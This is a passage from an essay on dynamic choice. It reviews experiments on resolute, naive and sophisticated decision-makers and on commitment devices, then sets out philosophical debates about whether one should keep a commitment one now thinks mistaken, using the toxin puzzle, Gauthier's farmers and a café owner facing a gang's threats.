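Fifty students at the University of York made decisions in 12 problems built on this pattern, some with one step and some with two. They also bid against each other for the right to play. The bids help tell the types apart because a sophisticated student, who foresees that she won't gamble at the second step, should bid less than a naive or resolute one. Of the 50 students, 25 were best described as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 whose preferences departed most clearly from expected utility, the numbers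 were 15, 12 and 1.

Hey and Lotito had expected resolute choice to be difficult and were surprised by how many people managed it. Some of the classifications were close, though. Under one set of assumptions, one student was 63 per cent likely to be naive and 31 per cent likely to be sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found a different mix among 71 students in Rome. In each of 27 problems, a student divided €40 between left and right, and the computer picked a side at random. The student then divided the money on that side between left and right again, and the computer picked again. At the end, each student received the winnings from one problem chosen at random.

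In one problem, left had a 60 per cent chance at every turn. Hey and Panaccione worked out what a moderately risk-averse person would do if she gave small chances more weight than expected utility allows. At the start, she would like to put €25.55 on left and, if left comes up, €18.33 of that on left again. A resolute person does this. A naive person starts the same way, but when left comes up she would rather split the €25.55 evenly. A sophisticated person foresees the even split and puts only €20 on left to begin with.

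This time the resolute description fitted 39 of the 71 students best, the sophisticated one 16 and the naive one 9. The other 7 seemed myopic, treating the first decision as though it were the last. But for 35 of the 71, no description fitted significantly better than all the others. One would expect this of people who maximise expected utility, since they have no inconsistency to deal with and all four descriptions fit them about equally well.

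*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, reports a later version of the experiment in which the researchers hid the odds. Students in Bari had to estimate them from a display of squares that kept switching between two colours. The researchers classified expected-utility maximisers separately and merged the naive and myopic types into one.

| Sample | Naive or myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated | Expected utility |
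|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, 50 students | 25 | 20 | 5 | Not separated |
| Rome, 71 students | 16 | 39 | 16 | Not separated |
| Bari, 58 paid students | 3 | 21 | 1 | 33 |

Another 58 students in Bari faced the same problems without pay, and 14 of them were resolute. Caferra and colleagues suggest that money may encourage more careful planning, but a difference of seven people between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

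The proportions vary too much from one sample to the next to serve as estimates for people in general. The results give little support to economists' usual assumption that inconsistent people are sophisticated. The number of resolute choosers is more encouraging, but the Roman students had to keep to their plans only briefly. The software made them wait 45 seconds before confirming the first division and 15 seconds before confirming the second, and the only temptation was a different split of the same money. Some students may not have had a plan, since anyone who divides her money in proportion to the chances will look perfectly consistent.

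### Bets on unknown odds

People who dislike unknown odds must sometimes either drop a plan or let outcomes that can no longer happen affect their choice, which violates consequentialism. Two groups of experimenters tested which they do.

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested 90 people in Mannheim with a bucket of 30 balls. Ten were yellow, and the other 20 were blue and green in unknown proportions. Participants chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and then between betting on "yellow or green" and betting on "blue or green". They also made both choices for a draw in which they knew the ball was not green. The two choices are then the same, because only yellow and blue are left.

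The experimenters left out six people who said they had no preference in at least one choice. Of the remaining 84 people, 46 avoided the unknown odds in both original choices by picking yellow in the first and "blue or green" in the second.

| After "not green" | Number of the 46 |
|---|---|
| Made the two choices alike, dropping one original bet | 35 |
| Kept both original bets | 6 |
| Did neither | 5 |

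Most of the 35 switched as if they had updated each possible mix of colours by Bayes' rule. About a sixth switched the other way, which fits the rival maximum-likelihood rule. Among all 84 people, 32 per cent were dynamically consistent, compared with 25 per cent expected from random choices, and 77 per cent satisfied consequentialism, compared with 50 per cent.

The participants in Mannheim chose for a case described to them in advance. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 157 people in Rotterdam received actual new information. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow. The mix of colours was the same for odd and even numbers, but participants didn't know how many cards were blue and how many were yellow. Each participant chose one colour to bet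 on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even.

Someone who dislikes unknown odds can bet on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even. This bet wins on exactly 67 cards whatever the mix, while betting on red in both cases wins on only 66. But once the experimenter announces that the card is odd, the first bet depends entirely on the number of blue cards, which none of the bettors knows, and red is the only color with known odds.

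Of the 22 people who disliked unknown odds and had hedged in this way, 17 switched to red after the announcement and 4 kept their bet. In the whole sample, 66 per cent were dynamically consistent, but this includes 43 people who had bet on red for both from the start and so had no hedge to lose. If those 43 don't count as consistent, the figure falls to 39 per cent.

There are two reasons for caution. The stakes were low, since the better bet was worth only about five cents more on average. Participants also did not know that they would get a second choice, so they had no reason to plan for it or decide in advance what they would do. Bleichrodt and colleagues observed a change of preference after news, which is not quite the same as a failure to carry out a plan.

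It is also unclear whether the people who switched had changed their beliefs. Learning that the card was odd gave them information about the draw but not about the mix of colours, and nobody's taste for money changed. They switched because of how they dealt with not knowing the odds, and better evidence about whether the card was odd or even could not have prevented that.

### Tastes that change with the date

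In ordinary life, weeks or years pass between a plan and the time to carry it out, and people may become impatient in the meantime. Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) shows how to separate impatience from other changes by asking people similar questions on two dates.

Suppose someone chooses today between $10 now and $11 in a week, and also between $10 in four weeks and $11 in five. If she takes the $10 in the first case and the $11 in the second, her choices fit a hyperbolic curve, and she will probably want the $10 when the four weeks are up. Suppose instead that she picks the $11 both times today, but takes the $10 when asked again in four weeks. Her discount curve can't explain this, because she was willing to wait the first time even when the $10 was available at once, so something else must have changed. Perhaps she has a bill to pay, or no longer trusts the experimenter to come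 back with the money, which would be a change of belief.

Roughly half of the people in Halevy's experiment who changed their minds over time were like the second person. Preference reversals over time are therefore poor evidence of hyperbolic discounting unless the experimenter has checked for other changes.

Money is awkward for testing impatience because people don't usually spend it as soon as they get it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used tedious work instead in *Working over Time* (2015). Their participants divided tasks such as transcribing blurred Greek letters between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they gave the earlier date about 9 per cent less work. In a companion experiment with money, the same kind of reversal was very small.

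Participants could also choose to make their advance decisions count. More than half did so when it was free, but few would pay even 25 cents. Those who had put off more work were more likely to commit, which suggests some self-knowledge. In an experiment by the economist Le Yaouanq, most people were naive about their own inconsistency, though most of these were better described as partially naive than completely naive. A partially naive person knows that she will lapse but underestimates how badly, so she may choose a penalty too small to stop her.

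### Paying to be bound

Field trials of commitment devices have higher stakes. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 customers a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but about 28 per cent of the customers opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

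Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. If the offer helped only the people who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. A surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, still showed an effect.

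These trials show that binding can change what people do for months. But Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give good reasons to doubt that the people who signed were the sophisticated ones. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts under which they would lose money unless they exercised often enough. Many accepted, and the contracts increased attendance. However, about half of those who accepted these contracts also accepted ones that penalised them for going too often.

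Somebody might have a good reason to want to exercise less, but hardly anyone has a reason to want both a contract to exercise more and a contract to exercise less. Some of the people who accepted both must have been confused, or have accepted because the offer sounded good. Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time, or thought they were. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

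That last result poses the biggest problem for estimating how many people are sophisticated from how many sign contracts. One possible explanation is that overconfident people sign because they expect to meet the target and never pay the penalty. If so, they would be less likely to sign if they understood themselves better. The savings and smoking trials still show what effects the devices had, but they don't show that the people who signed were right to think they needed them.

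### Asking in advance to be overruled

A savings account guards against the temptation to spend, which its owner may feel even while knowing she would be better off leaving the money alone. Self-binding directives in psychiatry instead deal with a change in what a person believes. For example, someone with bipolar disorder may sign a directive while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she refuses. She expects that during the episode she will sincerely believe nothing is wrong with her.

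Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, they analysed the explanations of 565 respondents, of whom 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives and 12 per cent rejected them. Among those in favour, 89 per cent said their thinking and decisions became distorted when they were unwell. Those against raised practical and ethical problems and worried about their human rights.

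The survey is unusually direct evidence that people expect their judgement to change, and that many want their present judgement to take priority. But respondents described past and expected future episodes while they were not in one. The survey cannot show how many would still approve of a directive after doctors had used it to treat them by force.

The Dutch Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, provides for such directives. A patient and the person responsible for their care write down the circumstances in which treatment should begin, what it may consist of, and how long it may last. An independent doctor must confirm that the patient is competent to make the decision. Compulsory treatment also needs authorisation from a judge, who decides whether the circumstances described in the directive have arisen.

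The main objection is that the later self may be right. Suppose a woman signs a directive in March naming a drug that has worked for her before. In August, while she is well, she learns that it is damaging her kidneys, but she doesn't get round to changing the form. In October she becomes manic and refuses the drug, citing the damage to her kidneys along with several reasons that make no sense. A doctor who treats every refusal as a symptom will miss the valid reason, which she would also have given in August.

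This doesn't seem to be a reason to reject directives altogether. The doctor can check a medical record for kidney damage without relying on the patient's judgement. Checking is harder when the disputed belief is about the patient's own life, such as whether her marriage was making her ill or whether treatment dulls something she values. Nobody else may be able to tell whether the illness produced that belief or merely made her willing to voice it. Even if a directive settles in advance whose judgement will count, that judgement may not be the better one.

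### Resolve on its own

Nothing forces Maya to fill her neighbour's tank as planned, and she faces no penalty if she doesn't. The best evidence about plans like hers comes from laboratory experiments, in which resolute choice best described 40 per cent of the students in York, 55 per cent in Rome and 36 per cent of the paid group in Bari. These figures make it hard to maintain that people never act on an earlier preference against a present one. People probably do so less often outside the laboratory, where the plan is older and the temptation is stronger. The gamblers and investors also had no commitment device, and they departed from their plans in a predictable direction.

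None of these experimenters tested what happens when someone who has resolved on a plan unexpectedly learns that it was a mistake. The students in Rome learned which side the computer had picked, and the gamblers learned whether they had won, but all of them had known in advance exactly what they might learn. To test whether resolve withstands a change of belief, an experimenter would need two groups with the same plan, only one of which had firmly resolved to carry it out, and would give both the same credible evidence against the plan. If the resolute group kept to the plan longer, the resolution itself would have had some effect. If that group kept to it equally long whether the evidence was strong or weak, the effect would look more like stubbornness.

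The participants also had nothing to gain from a reputation for keeping their plans. The computer in Rome picked left or right regardless of what a student would do next, whereas the driver in the desert decides whether to help by predicting whether the traveller will pay. A person may well try harder to keep a resolution when others treat her differently because they expect her to keep it. Governments that vow never to pay ransom are in that position, but experimenters cannot randomly assign their policies.

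## Is it rational to keep a commitment one now thinks mistaken?

Some people keep to a plan by resolve alone, at least when the stakes are small. Whether that is rational is a separate question, which philosophers often approach through a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983.

A billionaire shows Maya a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it. In the passage that Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, Kavka adds: "You are perfectly free to change your mind after receiving the money." She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for herself, and the billionaire is good at telling whether people mean what they say. Suppose she would give $10,000 to avoid the illness:

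| | Million paid | Million not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon the money is either in her account or it isn't, and drinking the toxin costs her $10,000 either way. The night before, she would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But she can foresee that she will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, and it is hard for people to intend to do something they are confident they won't do. Kavka concluded that people can't always form an intention just because they would benefit from having it.

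The puzzle resembles the hitchhiker's problem, except that the driver predicts what the traveller will do, while the billionaire pays for an intention. Maya could therefore sincerely intend to drink, collect the money, and then change her mind for a reason she hadn't foreseen. A doctor might tell her at breakfast that the toxin is lethal in combination with her medication, which would be a change of evidence. She might smell the vial and decide that a day's illness is much worse than she had supposed, which could be temptation distorting her judgement. Or she might stay up reading philosophy and conclude that past intentions never give anyone a reason to act, which would be a change in her standards of reasoning. Almost everyone would excuse her after the doctor's warning, but the other two cases are harder to judge.

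### Resolute choice and the principle it rejects

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) defends resolute choice by attacking a principle he calls separability. According to this principle, an agent at any point in a decision tree should choose as she would if the remaining choices had no history behind them. On Saturday evening, then, Maya should treat her neighbour's fuel tank as she would the tank of a stranger's car she had just come across. McClennen thinks a rational agent may reject separability.

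McClennen argues that a sophisticated chooser has to pay someone to hold her to the plan or settle for a worse one. The fee leaves her worse off by the standards of both her earlier and later selves, since both would rather have the money. She also loses some freedom and may be stuck if circumstances change. A resolute chooser gets the same result without paying. Decision theorists already tell naive choosers to become sophisticated because sophisticated choosers do better, and McClennen says the same reasoning should lead sophisticated choosers to become resolute.

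The two steps differ, though, because becoming sophisticated never requires a naive chooser to take an option she thinks worse than another one open to her at that moment, whereas being resolute sometimes does. McClennen has given her a good reason to want to be resolute, but a defender of separability can accept that and still say that filling the tank is a mistake.

According to McClennen, a resolute agent keeps to her plan if events turn out as she expected, but the plan need not take precedence when she "acquires new information about outcomes." So Maya can listen to the doctor. His theory fits temptation best, because a tempted agent has usually learned nothing new since she made her plan. He sets aside cases in which a force such as addiction overwhelms the will. He also concedes that the case for resoluteness weakens if the agent doubts her capacity to choose rationally. A night with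 the philosophy book might well give Maya such doubts, but she could be doubting either her judgment when she made the plan or her judgment now in rejecting it.

His exception for new information is also less clear than it looks, because a plan may already account for the news, as Maya's plan accounted for rain. If every piece of bad news released an agent from a plan, nobody could resolutely accept a risk.

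### Would it have been better never to have planned?

David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with a story adapted from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he gains nothing by returning the help. His neighbour can see this and won't help unless the first farmer can sincerely promise to help in return.

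Gauthier says that when the time comes for the farmer to keep his word, he should compare how his life will go if he keeps it with how it would have gone if he had never given it. If keeping it is at least as good, he should keep it, even if breaking it would have better consequences from then on. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best.

It is rational to keep a commitment one now thinks mistaken if doing so leaves one no worse off than having made no commitment, even if a better commitment was possible. If a buyer offers $100 for an object whose owner would have accepted $50, and the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. If buyers could back out whenever they realised they had offered too much, nobody would deal with them. But someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may",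 forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise if the meeting hardly matters.

By this test, Maya should drink the toxin, because she ends up with the equivalent of $990,000 and would have had nothing without the intention. In support, Gauthier says she would surely agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that would convince the billionaire. He argues that it must be better to make up her mind and sleep in her own bed.

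Gauthier's opponent grants that it would be useful to be the kind of person who drinks the toxin, and rational to turn oneself into one, but insists that drinking it is still irrational. Gauthier replies that rationality would then defeat its own purpose. He prefers to judge ways of deliberating by everything they make possible, including other people's cooperation, and to call an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. He admits that both positions are coherent. They disagree about whether an act is rational because the way of deliberating that led to it is rational.

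The doctor's warning releases Maya on Gauthier's account too, since dying would be worse than never having heard of the billionaire. In a footnote, Gauthier also allows that people may reasonably change their minds when their values and priorities change, but he leaves the details for another occasion. If the philosophy book persuades Maya to reject his test, he would think her mistaken, but he couldn't use the test to show her that.

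### A risk that turns out badly

Gauthier then changes the harvest story so that luck matters. After the farmer has received help, there is a 0.8 chance that returning it will be cheap and a 0.2 chance that it will be very costly. His numbers measure how well each man's life goes:

| | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each harvests alone | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, good luck | 8 | 10 |
| Both help, bad luck | 0 | 10 |
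| Only the neighbour helps | 10 | 0 |

Only an unconditional promise is useful to the farmer. If he promises to help whatever happens, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5. If he promises to help only if he is lucky, his neighbour can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than the 9 he gets by working alone, so the neighbour refuses.

Suppose the farmer makes the promise and is unlucky. Helping now leaves him with 0, but he would have had 5 if he had promised nothing, so by Gauthier's test he should break his word. But if he should break it when he is unlucky, he could not have given it sincerely, so he harvests alone and loses 1.4 on average.

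Gauthier had earlier held that the farmer should refer back to his original reasoning and carry on if it still looked sound given what he knew then. Gauthier gave this up because the farmer has since learned that the plan has made his life go worse. In Parfit's (2001) version of Gauthier's revised principle, it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

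This seems to be the hardest case for everyone. The farmer's aims haven't changed, nobody is tempting him, and he knows more than he did. Normally, that would be reason enough to follow his later judgement. But his neighbour's help depended on his willingness to ignore exactly this piece of bad luck.

Gauthier treats each promise as part of a policy and asks whether the agent is better off than if he had never adopted the policy. Suppose the farmer expects to make ten promises like this over his life, and the first turns out badly. Keeping it gives him 0 now and an expected 9 × 6.4 = 57.6 from the others, compared with 50 from always working alone, so he should keep it. If he expected to make only four, keeping the first would leave him with an expected 3 × 6.4 = 19.2, compared with 20 from working alone, so he should break it. Gauthier doesn't say which promises a policy should cover, and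 the farmer's decision can depend on whether he counts only promises about harvests or every promise he will ever make.

He ends by conceding that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who acts on them will do best as judged at every time. The farmer may knowingly make his life worse if his earlier expectations bind him, but he must forgo some worthwhile agreements if they don't.

### When the standard itself moves

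The farmer and Maya with her vial want the same things throughout, but people who give in to temptation often don't. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that this defeats both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts. In her example, before a coffee break, she ranks watching one episode of a television show first, none second, and two last. After the first episode, she would most like to watch a second, though she still prefers one to none. Later she returns to her original ranking.

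A sophisticated viewer foresees that she would watch a second episode, so she doesn't turn the television on. Gauthier's test therefore seems to favour resolving to watch only one. Even in the middle of the break, she thinks stopping after one is better than never having made the resolution. But Gauthier wanted the way of deliberating that serves the agent *best*, and by her present preferences, that way lets her watch two. He later suggested appealing to her preferences about more distant choices, since even now she would like to resist temptation tomorrow. Thoma replies that the viewer would prefer to make an exception today and resist tomorrow.

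McClennen instead treats a person's earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating. Each of them does prefer one episode to none. But if they are really separate, the later self never agreed to the plan, like a farmer whose neighbour has harvested half his field uninvited. If they are the same person, she has simply changed her mind, and it would be odd to keep serving a preference that nobody holds any more.

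Thoma suggests that many tempted people never stop wanting to be moderate and are only confused for a while about what they want. Someone like that should stop after one episode because that is what she really wants. She doesn't need an argument about commitments. The later preference can also be the truer one. A woman who planned to give birth without pain relief and asks for an epidural during labour may understand her own interests better than she did when she made the plan.

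This objection is strong when tastes shift, but it doesn't apply to the toxin puzzle, where Maya's wants are stable. It does have some force in the case of the philosophy book. If she has changed her view of what counts as a good reason, her earlier and later selves will each approve of the way of deliberating that supports their own conclusion.

### Plans that resist a second look

Michael Bratman defends commitments without asking people to do what they have just judged to be worse. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* begins with creatures who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate. They can't reopen every question, so they have habits that determine when they reconsider an intention, and often they carry on without thinking about it. Bratman judges those habits by their results, but he limits this approach to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship,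 which is following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

Bratman adds the condition, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that at the end of the plan the agent should be glad if she stuck to it and regret it if she didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice applies this to a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always looks worth taking, yet at the top he would be in agony that no amount of money could make up for. If he plans to stop at 10 but revises the plan whenever another step looks attractive, he will regret it, so he should stop at 10 with his $100,000.

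Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan to see this. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without missing the deadline, but she has to stop in time. She can do that by stopping at *some* reasonable point, whether or not she chose it in advance.

Bratman's condition works well for temptation that passes. Maya may well be glad tomorrow that she went for a run on a cold morning. The condition doesn't support drinking the toxin, because that evening she will have no reason to regret having left the vial full, and Bratman and Gauthier disagree about this case. The doctor's warning is a proper reason to reconsider. If Maya changes her standards, however, how the condition applies depends on which standards she will hold at the end. If the philosophy book convinces her permanently, she won't regret following it.

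Richard Holton's theory, which is closer to ordinary willpower, holds that people form resolutions to withstand desires they expect to feel later. They also expect those desires to affect their judgement, so if they reconsidered, they might sincerely conclude that giving in was best. It can therefore be rational not to reconsider. For example, a man who has resolved to stop smoking and is offered a cigarette at a party does better to refuse than to review the medical evidence while he is tempted.

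Holton thinks people should reconsider a resolution if circumstances turn out to be importantly different from those they expected. The difficulty is telling a real change from an excuse without reopening the question. When Maya's knee hurts at six in the morning, she may have an injury or she may just want to stay in bed. A sensible resolution might allow her to stop for a swollen knee but not for a sore one.

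Hinchman (2017) raises a deeper difficulty for Holton and Bratman, for whom intending to do something is supposed to make it rational to follow through, even if the agent would drop the intention on reconsidering it. It is hard to see why her view at the time of acting shouldn't decide what is rational for her then. Hinchman answers that a person who commits herself expects her later self to be caught up in the story she is living out.

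Holton mainly defends someone who *would* think her commitment mistaken if she reconsidered it. Maya has spent half the night reading and has already reconsidered. Holton could say that she was wrong to open the book if she knew how it was likely to affect her, but he has much less to say about what she should do once she has finished it.

### The past self as someone else

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Brian Hedden (2012) denies that a person's past intentions have any authority over her. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for a person depends only on her present state of mind. If she gives a friend with a headache some pills that she has good reason to think are painkillers, she has done what she ought to do from her own perspective, even if they are rat poison. This kind of guidance has to come from what she can take into account now.

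Hedden supports this with a theory of what a person's options are. He thinks an option must be something the agent can do, which rules out making it the case today that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. She must also believe she can do it, and her options must depend on her beliefs and desires. He concludes that her only options are the decisions she can make at that moment. A sequence such as "intend tonight, then drink tomorrow" is not one of them, so it is neither rational nor irrational. He applies the same reasoning to someone who buys a series of bets from a bookmaker that together lose her two cents. Each decision may be rational even though the series is bad for her.

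Hedden counts the advantages and disadvantages of making a decision as well as those of what follows it. The million dollars is therefore an excellent reason for Maya to decide at midnight to drink, if she can, but it gives her no reason to drink in the afternoon. Hedden can treat the doctor, the smell and the book alike, because in each case Maya should do what her beliefs and desires support at the time. This view is simple, but it implies that if the smell really changes what she wants, she makes no mistake in acting on the new desire.

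DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to agents who deal with predictors. He treats a person before and after she learns something as two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have different evidence. On this view, the earlier one may bind the later one if she can, and should if doing so is beneficial. But merely intending the later one to act doesn't bind her, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it.

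DiGiovanni's example is the predictor's game with two transparent boxes. The player resolves to leave the $1,000 behind. Then she sees that both boxes are full, and nothing she does can change what is in them. If she was never really bound, she will probably take both, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. DiGiovanni worries that people who think about such games overestimate the power of their intentions, and that they may make sacrifices for "fake" commitments without getting the benefits, because they could always have decided otherwise.

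Somers suggests that Maya, in the toxin puzzle, might persuade herself that the billionaire is lying and will make her drink. If she believed that at midnight, she could sincerely intend to drink, and she would wake up with the money and no need to drink. A false belief that one is bound can therefore help when someone pays for intentions, but it would not help a traveller whose driver can tell what the traveller will actually do.

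DiGiovanni thinks intentions seem to work in daily life because the later self has present reasons of her own to follow through. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym already has some momentum and a picture of herself getting fit, so going is easier than it would have been. Someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience, which gives her a reason to keep it. But he struggles to imagine working himself up so much that, with the open boxes in front of him, he would feel worse about taking both.

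He is probably right about most people and transparent boxes, but the line between intending to do something and being bound to do it may not be sharp. The resolute students in the laboratory did seem bound by their intentions, at least when little was at stake. People can learn from their own record how far to trust their intentions.

DiGiovanni also has a reply to arguments like the one about the couch. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the hitchhiker would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay in the city, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which the hitchhiker's mother meets him in the city and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She values her son's life as much as he does, but he is already safe, so burning the money would do nothing for him. A defender of Gauthier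 would answer that the mother made no agreement, but the two sides disagree about whether the hitchhiker, once in the city, counts as having made one.

### Why broken plans look irrational

People find some sequences of choices foolish, which is odd if no rational requirements hold across time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives the example of someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He explains this reaction by comparing two game shows.

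In one game show, a contestant can win a beach holiday or a skiing holiday and knows which box contains which. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts a $50 voucher in that box. A moment later she finds that she would rather ski, so she takes the other box and loses the voucher. In the other show, the prizes are a ranch holiday, which she slightly prefers, and a cruise, and she doesn't know which box contains which. There is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B, so she puts her voucher there. Then she learns that it is in box A, so she takes that box and loses the voucher.

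She gives up $50 both times, and Doody thinks each of her choices was reasonable when she made it. For her choice in the beach case to be reasonable, she only had to think she was at least as likely to keep her preference as to lose it. Yet people tend to think her foolish in the beach case and merely unlucky in the ranch case. She could have hidden her change of heart in the beach case by taking the box with the voucher, but in the ranch case she would look as if she had lost a bet whichever box she took.

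Doody's explanation is that people depend on one another and fickle people make poor partners, so people learn to want a flattering and believable story about themselves. When they pass up a chance to protect that story, they fail to serve something they care about *now*. Hedden can accept this, because the reason is a present desire. Doody's account also explains why new evidence excuses people so readily. If her doctor had told the contestant she was allergic to salt water, nobody would think less of her for going skiing.

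Hinchman uses stories to explain how following through can be rational, while Doody uses them to explain why it can seem required even if it isn't. If Doody is right, the feeling that it is foolish to drop a plan is weak evidence that dropping it is irrational. Explaining why people believe in requirements across time would not prove that there are none, and Doody doesn't try to prove that.

### A power to bind oneself

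In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that ideally rational agents would need to be able to bind themselves. One of their puzzles concerns Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the garden. A single piece never makes the difference between eating finitely many and infinitely many, so she does better to eat each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she decides about them one at a time, she eats them all and is expelled. She could stay in the garden if she were able to bind herself to stop after, say, a thousand pieces.

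Eve gets no new evidence and faces no new temptation, and each of her decisions seems right. Her trouble is that she lacks the power to bind herself. In 2010, Christopher Meacham compared the proposal to the suggestion that ideally rational agents must be able to choose at random, which he thinks is clearly false. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is more sympathetic to both ideas. It seems strange to call someone irrational for lacking an ability, as it would be to call Ulysses irrational for having no rope.

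Schwarz says that an agent who binds herself in this way turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. If Maya could do this, she would drink the toxin in the afternoon, even after the doctor's warning, unless she had built in an exception for it. But she wouldn't *decide* to drink it, so there would be no decision to call rational or irrational. Arguments about keeping a commitment one now thinks mistaken therefore concern only people who are still free to break it.

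Some philosophers go further and recommend binding oneself in advance for situations one may never meet. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the player would take it alone. Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that everyone should already be bound to take just the closed box. Schwarz answers with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the closed box only for people who *would have taken both* in the original game. Everyone sensible takes both boxes in the new game, so those already bound as Spohn advises get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000.

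One of Schwarz's readers objected that people reward trustworthiness every day, whereas demons who punish it are rare. That is a fair point about ordinary life. Schwarz replied that ordinary people also care about integrity and reputation, which gives them other reasons to be trustworthy. Whether one benefits from binding oneself in advance depends on which predictors one is likely to meet, and general principles of rationality can't settle that.

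### Where the two sides agree

Both sides would tell Maya to bind herself before midnight if she could do it easily and the billionaire would accept it. Gauthier would strap her to the couch if necessary, and DiGiovanni says that an agent who can bind her later self to avoid a loss ought to do so. Both would also tell her not to drink from the vial if the doctor warned her that it was lethal.

They also agree that the way she will reason in the afternoon limits what she can credibly plan at midnight. Gauthier thinks the farmer can't sincerely promise to do something he expects to see good reason not to do. DiGiovanni thinks an intention is not a commitment if the later self remains free and will see no reason to honour it.

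If Maya wakes up free, healthy and a million dollars richer, Gauthier says that she should drink, while Hedden's view implies that she should not. Someone who only wants to forecast her behaviour doesn't have to settle that disagreement, but does need to know which view she will accept in the afternoon and whether she will act on it.

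## Does a policy of refusing threats survive the arrival of a threat?

Suppose that Maya has moved to her new city and opened a café. Every year a gang demands money from some of the local cafés, and it always wrecks those that refuse. The gang is the threatener, which declares it will do harm unless someone meets its demand, and the café owner is the target of that demand. Conceding costs an owner £30,000, and a wrecked café costs her £100,000. The gang knows which owners concede and which refuse. In any year it threatens a conceder with probability 0.5 and a refuser with probability 0.1.

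| Policy | Chance of a threat | Cost if a threat comes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

Maya tells everyone that she will never pay. In March the gang comes anyway. Paying would now cost her 30 and refusing would cost her 100. Her policy of refusing was attractive because it made a visit unlikely, but that no longer helps her. The hitchhiker who reaches the city has at least been rescued in return for his payment. Maya is more like Gauthier's unlucky farmer, because she has to take the loss that comes with her policy even though it failed to keep the gang away.

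She may still have an ordinary reason to refuse. If paying would make her known as someone who gives in, she would expect to lose 15 a year from then on instead of 10. Refusing costs her 70 more today and saves 5 a year, so refusing is worthwhile if she expects to keep the café for more than 14 years after this one. She would have that reason even if she had never adopted a policy. To see whether the policy itself gives her a reason, suppose she is selling the café in December and nobody else will hear how she answered.

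### Two kinds of bad news

In January, Maya put the probability of a visit from the gang at 0.1 and knew that a visit would cost her 100. She had already accounted for this bad luck. Based on what she knew in January, the expected cost is still 10 for refusing and 15 for conceding, and nothing that happened in March shows a mistake in either figure.

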